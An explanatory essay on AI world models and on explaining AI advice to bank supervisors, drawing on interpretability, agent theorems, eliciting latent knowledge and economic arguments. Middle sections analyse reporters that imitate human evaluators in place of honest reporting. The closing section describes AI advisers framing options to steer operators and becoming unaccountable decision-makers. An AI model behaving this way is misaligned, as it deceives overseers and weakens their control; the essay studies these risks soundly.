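# Internal world models of AI systems and the explanation of AI advice to supervisors

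## Internal world models, supervisors and explanations

An internal world model is a representation that an AI system holds of the state or workings of something outside it and uses to produce its output. People who take advice from the system have their own picture of the same part of the world, which may differ from the system's. The difference matters most when someone has to justify a decision based on the advice. Banks and the public authorities that oversee them have to do this more often than most, because they must give reasons when they refuse a loan or issue an order to a bank.

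### A warning about a bank

Suppose a bank examiner at a central bank uses an AI system that processes payment data, and one morning it gives a 90 per cent probability that a mid-sized bank will run short of cash within ten days. The bank's last quarterly return looked healthy, its treasurer reports nothing unusual, and the examiner sees no trouble in the payment figures. The examiner must decide whether to act on the warning and record the reasons for that decision. If the examiner demands daily reports or asks for an emergency loan to be made ready, and word gets out, depositors may start a run and cause the shortage that the system predicted. If the examiner waits and the warning was right, the bank may fail with nobody prepared.

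Similar systems exist. In *Detection of Bank Liquidity Stress using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Triepels and Heuver (2023) used 14 years of daily records from ten banks that had at some point come under liquidity stress, meaning that they could no longer meet short-term payments. They trained a network on 76 daily figures for each bank, covering its balances, payments, borrowing from other banks, collateral and required reserves, to estimate the probability that the bank was under stress that day. The network often detected stress well before the public knew of it, though it was unreliable for two of the ten banks. The paper leaves to future work the generation of explanations for these predictions, which the examiner also lacks. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, presents a tool for currency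 markets that combines a forecast of market stress with a daily display of the indicators that mattered most for it.

The examiner is a supervisor in two senses. In writing on AI, a supervisor is any person or body that must judge an AI system's advice. In finance, a supervisor is a public authority that oversees banks, insurers or markets, or a member of its staff. The term "financial supervisor" avoids confusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), a speech by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, uses the word in the financial sense and includes making banks attentive to the risks of AI among supervisors' duties. Different people can fill the two roles. When a bank uses AI to screen loans, the loan officer who accepts or overrides the output supervises the AI, and the financial supervisor examines how well the bank manages this. One person familiar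 with the matter told The Daily Record (2026) that AI now comes up in every bank examination.

### What it takes for a network to contain a model

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. In the simpler of the two networks that Triepels and Heuver compared, the input is a list of the day's figures, x. The network multiplies these figures by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and sets every negative sum to zero, which gives a second list, h = f(Wx + b). It then takes a weighted sum of h and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is the stress probability. The numbers in h are called activations, the values the network computes internally while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every bank and every day. Large language models also have weights and activations, but far more of them.

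Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit known cases. No one assigns meanings to the activations, so whatever they come to represent is a by-product of training. Some may track something that does not appear in the input, such as whether other banks have lost confidence in this one. A quantity that the system represents but no one observes directly is called a latent variable.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria that an experimenter can check to decide whether a representation amounts to a model of the world, and illustrates them with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera observes the room, and the observation function, α, stands for everything that turns the room into input data, X. The network, f, turns X into an output, Y, which here is the commands to the motors.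 The network is then split in two somewhere in the middle. The front half, f₁, computes the activations, Z, from the camera image, and the back half, f₂, computes the motor commands from Z.

The candidate world model, M, is the robot's position on a floor plan. A person could look at the room and mark the position on the plan, which gives a function φ from states of the room to positions. Someone could also compute a position from the network's activations with a function g. The network contains the world model if both functions give the same position for every state w of the room, so that φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))). Real networks satisfy such an equation only roughly. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, but they read it as evidence of a model that explains part of the network's behaviour, with rules of thumb perhaps explaining the rest.

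The function g is a probe. To build one, researchers collect activations for many inputs where they already know the fact of interest, then train a simple function to predict that fact from the activations. The function is usually a weighted sum, and sometimes a small network with one or two hidden layers. It must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the robot's location itself, and its success would show only that the camera image held enough information and that the front half of the network had preserved it. Worse, one could pick any g, define φ as its output, and claim that every network models something.

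Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. The input to φ is something like a living room or a bank rather than a list of numbers, so "simple" often has to mean that a person can describe φ in understandable terms. Li and colleagues admit that this class is vague. A network could represent a bank in an orderly way that no examiner could put into words. With φ restricted like this, that representation would not count as a world model, and probes would find only what people already know how to look for.

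If the examiner could calculate a bank's cash position by adding up a few of the 76 figures, a simple probe that found it in the activations would reveal nothing about the network. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function can compute it directly from the input. This condition excludes more than one might expect. They cite a theorem by Floris Takens showing that, for a smooth deterministic system with n dimensions, windows of 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct the dynamics of the whole system. A bank is not such a system, but a long run of payment data may still contain much of what a probe later finds inside the network. Li and colleagues also set a condition for the output. A network trained to estimate stress will carry a number for stress near its output, so they call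 a model *emergent* only if no simple function can recover it from the output.

None of this shows that the network uses the model. The back half might not use the activations that the probe is based on, and with thousands of activations, some weighted sum may well match some fact about the world by accident. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activations so that the probe gives a different position on the floor plan, then see whether the motors respond as they should for a robot in that position. If a chosen aspect of the output changes predictably when the model is altered, the model is *causal*. If the model completely determines the output, as the floor plan does for the vacuum cleaner, it is *causally complete*. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete model inside ChatGPT, and for general-purpose systems they expect at best *local* models, which operate only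 for some kinds of input. Their example of a causal but incomplete model is a single neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews. When researchers fixed its value, the mood of the text that the network generated changed.

The causal condition matters most to the examiner. A probe might show that the activations contain information about the bank's dependence on one large lender, but only an intervention can show that this information contributed to the alarm.

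### Other uses of the term

The idea of an internal world model is older than neural networks of this kind. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Li and colleagues' definition leaves out anticipation and covers only the current state. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that shows what is missing. At the bottom is a look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system is better, since a reader can use it to find the planet closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also gives tomorrow's positions, but predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that works from the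 forces.

Researchers who build robots and other agents mostly use "world model" to mean something close to a simulator. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the modern idea to agents that learn how the world changes in response to their actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly, but gives most space to models that predict the next observation, either from the history alone or from the history plus a chosen action. A model trained without a record of actions averages over the actions people took, which Zhu points out limits its use for choosing what to do next. The types of data that Triepels and Heuver list include none for a supervisor's interventions. A network trained without such data may represent a bank's present condition well and still predict poorly whether an order to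 stop paying dividends would save it.

Other researchers test for a world model by studying a system's behaviour rather than the inside of its network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. A system that has recovered such a world should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and should distinguish histories that lead to different states. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also uses behaviour, deriving a model of the environment from an agent's choices and its goals.

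Li and colleagues decline to define the term this way. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to say that the table contains a model of the game. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different descriptions of the world may be predictable from the same activations, in which case a standard probe cannot distinguish which one the network uses. This objection is weaker when an intervention supports the probe's result, but only for the inputs that someone has tried. Probing also requires access to a system's activations, so an examiner who can only run test cases on a vendor's system has to rely on the behavioural test.

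### How the system's model can differ from the supervisor's

The warning may have surprised the examiner simply because the system has more facts. It processes every payment daily, while the examiner relies on quarterly returns and a few summary figures. Perhaps three lenders declined to renew their overnight loans on Monday. The examiner can easily understand that fact and check it with a telephone call, so the gap closes as soon as somebody passes it on.

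Advice is harder to explain if the system and the examiner have different ontologies, the sets of categories in which they describe the world. An examiner's categories include capital, liquidity and the quality of loans, while the network may use some combination of payment times, collateral and counterparties that predicts trouble but has no name. The examiner then needs a translation from what the system represents into statements in human categories. Sometimes a short translation exists. For example, probes of networks trained on the board game Othello give different results depending on whether the researcher describes the board in the standard way or inverts it according to whose turn it is. A bank's condition may not translate as neatly. Zhu stresses that an agent's learned internal state need not correspond one to one with the true state of its environment, since the learned state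 keeps what is useful for prediction and decisions. The economist Markus Brunnermeier calls the resulting imbalance between people and AI "asymmetric understanding".

The system's model may also be wrong. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It tended to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because the malignant lesions in its training data more often had a ruler beside them. A network for banks could make a similar mistake if most of the troubled banks in its training data came from one crisis, by linking stress to some incidental feature of those years. Even a network that predicts accurately can have a wrong model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that a network predicted planetary orbits well while implying a nonsensical law of gravity.

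In all of these cases, the examiner sees only a high number with no visible grounds. If the number reflects an undisclosed fact, the examiner has reason to act. If it reflects an irrelevant cue like the ruler, the examiner has reason to ignore the warning. If it reflects an unnamed category, the examiner must decide how far to trust something that no one can restate. The cases can also overlap, as when a system has an extra fact about the overnight loans but a mistaken idea of what it implies. Much of the value of an explanation lies in helping the examiner tell which case applies.

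### Explaining, validating and auditing

An explanation accounts for a particular output, including why it concerns this bank and why the figure is 90 per cent today. A faithful explanation states what produced the output, while a plausible one gives a reason that would have been good enough, whether or not it played any part. An explanation that cites a representation of the bank's dependence on one lender is faithful only if it meets the causal condition, meaning that the representation affected the output.

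Validation means checking whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, divides this work into assessing the design, assumptions and data ("conceptual soundness"), comparing outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor the model as conditions change. "Model" there means the whole quantitative method that turns data into estimates, so the entire payment network would be a model in the regulators' sense, whatever it represents inside. When a model's theoretical construction is impractical to evaluate, the regulators suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank could look to it for principles when running a conventional stress-detection network but not when asking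 a chatbot to detect stress.

An audit is an examination of a system and its records by someone independent of those who built or run it. Under the same guidance, a bank's internal auditors judge whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow its policies. They generally do not repeat the validation. An auditor reviewing the examiner's warning would want to know who approved the system, which version produced the 90 per cent, and what data it had that morning.

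Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A system can pass much of its validation because its past warnings came true, even if nobody can explain any of them. An explanation can also be faithful when the output is bad. An explanation of the skin-lesion network that pointed to the ruler would have been accurate, and it would have exposed a fault that good test scores had hidden. An auditor may find every record in order for a system that misjudges banks.

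The examiner who must decide by the evening has no time to commission a validation or an audit, and has to rely on the last validation report and whatever explanation came with the warning. If that explanation is plausible but not faithful, the examiner may be worse off than with no explanation, because it can make a mistaken warning as convincing as a sound one.

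## What has been proved about translating between world models

The examiner's problem assumes that the system has a world model to translate. Researchers have proved that some capable systems must have one. They have also found conditions under which a latent variable in one model must follow from the variables in another, and have shown why a system trained on correct answers may still fail to report what its model represents. The proofs concern idealised agents, so their value to a bank or a financial supervisor depends on how far the assumptions hold in practice.

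### Whether a capable system must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of long-term goals, an outsider can use its choices to reconstruct how its environment works. Such an agent therefore cannot work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing its surroundings.

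The proof treats the environment as a finite set of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). A world model here means a table of these probabilities that is accurate to within a known error. Such a model predicts future states, unlike the vacuum cleaner's floor plan, which recorded only the present. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

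A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must achieve every goal up to a depth n with at least 90% of the best possible strategy's probability of success. If the best strategy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, for example, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem needs no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

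To recover the table, an outsider gives the agent a series of goals that can each be met in two ways, and watches what it does first. Suppose an agent manages a bank in a simulated market, and the outsider wants to know the probability p that deposits rise in the week after the bank raises its savings rate from a certain starting state. The goal requires the agent to return to that state 100 times and raise the rate each time. If the agent starts with one action, it succeeds if deposits rise at most r times. If it starts with a different action, it succeeds if they rise more than r times. The agent therefore has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first action.

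The second outcome is almost certain when r = 0, and the first is almost certain when r = 100. As r increases, a perfect agent switches from the second to the first at the median number of rises. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most 29 rises is 46 per cent and the chance of at most 30 is 55 per cent, so the agent switches at r = 30 and the outsider can estimate p as 30/100. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state fills in the table.

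An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. The theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0068 for goals of depth 10,001. Raising the failure rate to 90 per cent only triples these bounds. An agent with even a low but reliable rate of success at very long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model of its environment.

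The bound is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, the failure rate is 10 per cent and the depth is 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times p. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still have no useful estimate of how often a healthy-looking bank fails, which is one of the things a financial supervisor most wants to know.

The paper also tests the recovery on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered table's average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n.

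The theorem does not cover some useful systems. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs to rank its actions but not to know the odds, and the paper proves that no procedure can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. The network that Triepels and Heuver trained to detect liquidity stress chooses no actions, so the theorem does not apply to it. For the agents the theorem does cover, the proof shows that the information in the table is present in the agent's policy, the rule that turns goals and past events into actions. It does not show that the agent uses the table to plan, so the proof alone cannot establish that an explanation based on the table is faithful.

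The agent can also succeed at many goals without separating cause from effect among things that happen together. If a bank's deposits and its share price always fall in the same week, the agent cannot tell from the table which fall caused the other. But an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent must learn causal relations to perform well when its environment changes.

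A banking system satisfies few of the assumptions. Much of it is hidden, a failed bank rarely comes back, and the odds change after a crisis. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent sees the whole state. The new proof also covers agents that choose partly at random, if the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin in every dilemma and still meet the standard, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that do not randomise, the proof needs only much simpler goals, each offering two sequences to choose from, and the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

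The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and nothing limits the time available. An agent can therefore do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. It needs to know the odds for that first choice, but it never needs to find out where it is, and it may achieve the goal without any sign of having done so. The guarantee no longer holds if the goals refer to observations instead, and Cifuentes notes that an agent may then be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world. By the same reasoning, a system trained to keep a bank solvent would have to learn about solvency, while one trained to keep the bank's reported capital above the legal minimum might only have to learn how the reports are produced.

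Another difficulty in finance is that nobody tells the system which situation it is in. A bank's figures one morning may look the same in a quiet market and at the start of a bank run, although the right response differs. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both situations must reach that morning with different memory contents in each. The proof requires that any nearly optimal course of action is likely enough to pass through the state where the situations look the same, that the good actions in the two situations do not overlap, and that a wrong action reduces performance by at least a fixed amount.

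The two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each η is the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance, divided by the product of the chance of reaching that morning, the discount for delay and the loss from a wrong action. For a shortfall of 0.01, a chance of 0.5, a discount of 0.8 and a loss of 0.2, each η is 0.125, so the distributions differ by at least 0.75. If the two situations were equally likely, someone who knew how to interpret the memory could identify the situation correctly at least 87.5 per cent of the time.

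The theorem does not specify what form the difference takes. To recover the probabilities of what happens next, Yamin and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that the memory is enough to estimate how well the agent would do on a set of additional test goals. Even then, an outsider can recover only the aspects of the environment that those goals test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds a similar limit with bets. An agent's choices between fair bets do not in general identify its full predictions, even if every choice is optimal, because they show only which outcome is more likely. Bets on the same event at several odds reveal the probability itself.

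Recovering a predictive model this way does not make it readable. The table for the 20-state test environment already has 2,000 entries. Rounding each of the 76 daily figures in Triepels and Heuver's data to "high" or "low" would give 2⁷⁶ possible states, about 7.6 × 10²², and no one could compile a table that large, let alone read it. The table also uses the outsider's categories, because the outsider had to name the states to set the goals. It shows what the agent must have learned about those states, but not what categories the agent itself uses.

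### When one model's variables translate into another's

Two models can make the same predictions with entirely different internal variables, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made about scientific theories. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when translation between such models is still possible. They consider two reasoners who assign the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They look for conditions on the first reasoner's variable that guarantee it is a function of the second's, whatever variables the second uses.

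Wentworth and Lorell require a latent variable to meet two conditions, and they call one that meets both a natural latent. Under *mediation*, the variable accounts for everything that two observations have in common, so once its value is fixed, one observation provides no further information about the other. Under *redundancy*, either observation alone is enough to determine the variable's value. Their standard example is temperature. Distant parts of a gas at equilibrium share nothing but their temperature, and measuring any one part reveals it.

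A loan book can have a natural latent too. Suppose a bank has lent to 10,000 households in one region, half of them north of a river and half south of it. In a good year 2 per cent of the borrowers default, and in a recession 6 per cent do. Apart from the effect of the regional economy, defaults in the north and south are unrelated, so the state of that economy satisfies mediation. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy. Each half has about 100 defaults in a good year, with a standard deviation of 10, and about 300 in a recession, with a standard deviation of 17. Two analysts who each saw only one half of the book could therefore almost always identify the state of the economy and agree on it.

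Suppose that an AI system has a variable that tracks the regional economy in an unfamiliar internal code, and that the examiner explains the same defaults by household incomes and house prices. If the examiner's concepts also account for everything that the northern and southern loans have in common, they must determine the value of the system's variable. This is because an analyst could calculate that value from the northern loans alone or from the southern loans alone. Given the examiner's concepts, the northern and southern loans are independent, so the two calculations are independent as well. But the calculations always give the same result, and two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies. The system's variable therefore has only one possible value for any given values of the examiner's concepts.

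No weaker condition would give this guarantee. An examiner could use the northern loan records themselves, instead of an abstract concept, to explain whatever the two halves share. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once the northern records are known, the southern records add no information about them. The guarantee must cover every possible examiner, including this one, so the northern records must determine the system's variable. By the same argument, the southern records must also determine it, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

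By contrast, redundancy fails for a variable that tracks whether a certain northern factory is about to close. The factory employs 30 of the northern borrowers and none of the southern ones. Late payments by its workers may reveal its condition in the northern records, but the southern records contain no trace of it. An examiner could explain everything the two halves share by the regional economy alone, and have no concept from which the factory's condition follows. A translation may still exist, for instance if the examiner also follows local employers, but the theorem does not guarantee one. The warning about the mid-sized bank could well depend on such a variable, since trouble at one bank need not show up elsewhere.

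Redundancy also depends on how much data there is. If each half of the book held only 50 loans, two defaults in the north would hardly distinguish a good year from a recession, because the probability of exactly two is 19 per cent in a good year and 23 per cent in a recession. The theorem allows for some error of this sort. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always agree. Someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority.

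The requirement that both sides make the same predictions is harder to meet, because the examiner and the system disagree about the bank. But the theorem applies to any set of observations on which they do agree, so it might give them a shared vocabulary for ordinary days and ordinary banks. Someone could then try to use that vocabulary to explain why they disagree. However, natural latents do not always exist, and where one does, the theorem guarantees that there is a function from one set of variables to another but does not provide the function. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the two sides still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

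### Why correct answers do not guarantee an honest report

Even if a translation exists, someone has to get the system to use it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted pictures look best. Some plans would let a thief leave a fake diamond in front of the camera. The system must somehow represent the swap to predict the picture correctly, but the picture looks fine. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report such facts when people ask about them.

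The obvious method is to attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which takes the predictor's activations and answers questions. People train it on questions whose answers they know and hope that it will also answer other questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this method could produce. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents that is relevant to the question and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the evidence that people can see.

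Suppose a central bank has a network that predicts the payments and returns of every bank, and attaches a reporter to say whether a given bank's loans are worth what its books claim. To train the reporter, examiners collect 1,000 old cases in which the bank's file was accurate and their own conclusion was right. The direct translator answers all of them correctly because the network's model of these banks is good, and the human simulator does too because an examiner with an accurate file reaches the right conclusion. The training error therefore gives no basis for favouring one reporter over the other.

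In case 1,001, the bank's managers have entered collateral at three times its value, so their file looks sound. But the payment data show that many borrowers pay their interest with new loans from the same bank, and the network's forecasts account for this. The direct translator answers that the loans are not worth their book value, while the human simulator answers that they are, because an examiner reading the file would think so. The central bank could not have learned from any score on the first 1,000 cases which reporter it had.

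A mistake in the training cases would make things worse, because training would then favour the human simulator. If one of the 1,000 files had been false and the examiners had missed it, the answer recorded as correct would be wrong. The direct translator would score 999 and the human simulator 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The builder can first try better training cases. Staff at the central bank could forge some files themselves and supply the true answers, which would expose a simulator of an ordinary examiner. It would not expose a simulator of the best imaginable examiner, who checks for every trick a person could devise. That simulator would still miss a fraud that depends on something no person understands. AI tools could improve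 the examiners' understanding, but training may discover predictive patterns with far less effort than people need to understand them, even with such help. People might instead adopt whatever model predicts best, but its variables may no longer include familiar ones such as "loan" or "collateral", in which case nobody could use it to label the cases.

The builder can also keep the training cases as they are and favour reporters that compute in a certain way. One option is to favour simple reporters, but this fails if the predictor is large enough. A direct translator needs a kind of dictionary that grows with the predictor's model, while a simulator needs a model of an examiner, which does not grow, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two. The builder can instead penalise reporters that draw on the last stages of the predictor's calculation, where it has already computed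 what people will see. This fails if the predictor can compute what an examiner will believe before it computes what is true, as it could with a forger too skilful ever to be caught.

Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time. The direct translator can reuse results that the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to reproduce an examiner's reasoning from scratch in each case. Training on cases that require a lot of this reasoning might therefore make the penalty favour the translator, but the researchers could not show that suitable cases exist. They judged every method by its worst case, however unlikely, so their counterexamples do not show that ordinary training is likely to produce a simulator.

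### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards, and arrows show what influences what. Arrows into a decision show what information the decision-maker has. In a diagram of the loan example, the true value of the loans influences both the bank's file and its payments. The file and the payments influence the system's answer, but only the file influences the examiner's verdict. The answer and the verdict determine the reward. No arrow goes from the true value of the loans to the reward, because the people who give the reward cannot see that value.

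The diagram allows exact definitions. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable asked about, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose decision is honest but not truthful, because the referee overrules a correct call in the mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

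Under some technical conditions, an agent's honest answers are also true if its observations are sufficient to settle the question and its performance stays close enough to the best possible however the circumstances change. Its model is then so accurate that its best guess is always right, so rewarding true answers would amount to rewarding honest ones. But developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true, and the paper distinguishes two cases.

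- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward under all circumstances is dishonest. It simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent.

The proof for an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training compares two reward rules. One rewards the answer that is most likely to be true given what the agent can observe, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both rules reward the same answers during training, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. The rules reward different answers on the first false file, where an agent that has internalised the second rule gives the evaluator's answer.

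The theorem assumes that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of the agents that perform equally well. Once this is granted, the conclusion follows quickly. The theorem rules out certainty about an agent's honesty based on its answers alone. A central bank, for example, could not infer from a perfect score on the 1,000 accurate files that the reporter would also be honest about a false one. The theorem gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with a method that yields an honest agent 99 times out of 100, as long as the developers cannot exclude the other case.

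The negative result holds even though several other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the evaluator use the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them, so the problem of differing ontologies that Wentworth and Lorell address does not arise. The evaluator also has a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information. An examiner who shared all of the system's concepts would therefore still have no guarantee of an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues point out that when concepts are not shared and nothing in the system's model corresponds to the question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

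The result about predictable mistakes requires that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. This assumption fits banking badly, because a warning that a bank faces a run may start that run.

A latent variable can later become observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had only inferred until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Similarly, when a bank fails, its liquidators find out what the loans were worth, and a central bank could train a reporter on their findings instead of the examiners' opinions. That would remove some mistakes from the training data. But a bank whose false accounts nobody ever discovered would still appear in the data as sound. If a capable system could learn to predict which frauds escape notice, the developers would be rewarding it for dishonest answers.

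Friedl and colleagues explain why the theory of incentives, which studies how to make people reveal private information, does not solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auction takes the bidders' preferences as given and rewards honesty on that occasion, when a real object is being sold. Training, however, shapes the system's preferences, and the developers want honest answers later, when no reward depends on them.

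The theorem does not rule out methods that make training favour the honest agent. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes using one syntax in the training data for verified facts and another for things that people have merely claimed. A user could then ask for the fact instead of what a person would say. Bengio expects such a system to withhold knowledge at times but not to lie, and accepts that this does not fully solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems of this type. Both claims could be true if the marking makes training favour honest predictors, because training would then no longer be indifferent. The marking would need to have this effect even for kinds of facts that nobody has ever been able to verify.

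The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it also does not apply to methods that look inside the system, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. But access to the activations is not enough. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe takes the predictor's activations as input and can still become a human simulator, because only its answers affect its training. A probe trained on the same 1,000 accurate files would be just as ambiguous, since it might detect either the true value of the loans or an examiner's likely opinion of that value. To tell which, a supervisor would need either a false file for which someone knows the truth, or evidence about how the network computes its answer that does not come from the examiners' labels.

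## Economic arguments about AI advice that supervisors cannot follow

A central bank that cannot tell whether its AI system is honest might still use it if the system only advises and people make the decisions. Some economists doubt that this condition offers much protection. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that an adviser whose reasoning nobody can follow may, in effect, end up making the decisions. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton University argues that human approval loses most of its value when the approver cannot understand the action. He also fears that AI agents in the markets will predict central banks far better than central banks can predict them.

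### From adviser to decision-maker

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, consider a cautious authority whose leaders let AI give basic advice but insist that a person makes every decision. The AI works from its own representation of the financial system, which the staff may be unable to understand. When they use the AI to search for weak points or compare responses to a crisis, they "might have no choice but to accept its advice", especially if one option looks sensible and the other disastrous. Danielsson and Uthemann add that an AI optimising for the best outcome may present the options this way, as human advisers do, so that its operators do not pick a worse one.

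Suppose the examiner's system recommends an emergency loan to the mid-sized bank tonight, and forecasts that three other banks will also fail if the central bank refuses. The examiner is free to refuse, and either choice will be recorded as a human decision. But the only forecast of what a refusal would cause comes from the same unreadable model, and the examiner has nothing of similar quality to compare it with. An examiner who wrongly approves the loan has at least followed the best available advice, while one who wrongly refuses it has let four banks fail.

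Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an authority would come to ask the system such a question because trust grows on easier work. If a system does simple, repetitive tasks as well as the staff and much more cheaply, senior managers will welcome it and give it harder ones. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, compares this to the Peter principle, the observation that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. The record that led to the promotion may contain little evidence about the new job. A system that handled 995 routine cases correctly and got all 5 unusual ones wrong would still score 99.5 per cent.

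The last stage is dependence, when the authority can no longer work without the system and switching it off looks more dangerous than following its advice. Danielsson and Uthemann, in *Taking advantage of AI*, call a system in this position a "shadow decision-maker".

A second opinion may not help supervisors much. Danielsson and Uthemann expect authorities and banks to buy from the same few AI vendors, and each vendor's system will probably have a single representation of the financial system. If that representation leads a bank into misconduct, an authority using the same vendor's system may fail to identify it. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different systems from the firms they oversee and consult several vendors on important questions. But when those systems disagree, supervisors have to choose between recommendations whose reasoning they cannot follow.

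The problem would become apparent if a bank challenged a decision in court. A human supervisor can explain the logic of a decision, and the authority can explain the guidelines it gave that supervisor. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that with AI, the individual decision and the guidelines are no longer separate, and the system may be unable to explain why it judged the decision lawful.

### Six criteria for using AI

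Danielsson and Uthemann do not oppose AI in supervision and expect it to outperform people at much routine work. They offer six criteria for judging where it is suitable. By these criteria, AI is far better suited to most microprudential tasks, which concern the conduct and safety of single firms, than to macroprudential tasks, which concern the stability of the financial system. The table gives their ratings for one task of each kind.

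| Criterion | Question | Microprudential risk management | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or not available |
| Mutability | How far do the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Fully |
| Objectives | Can people give the system clear objectives? | Mostly clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Who has the power to decide? | A single decision-maker | Several, in different countries |
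| Responsibility | Can anyone assign responsibility for damage to a person? | Clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How serious are mistakes? | Moderate | Very severe |

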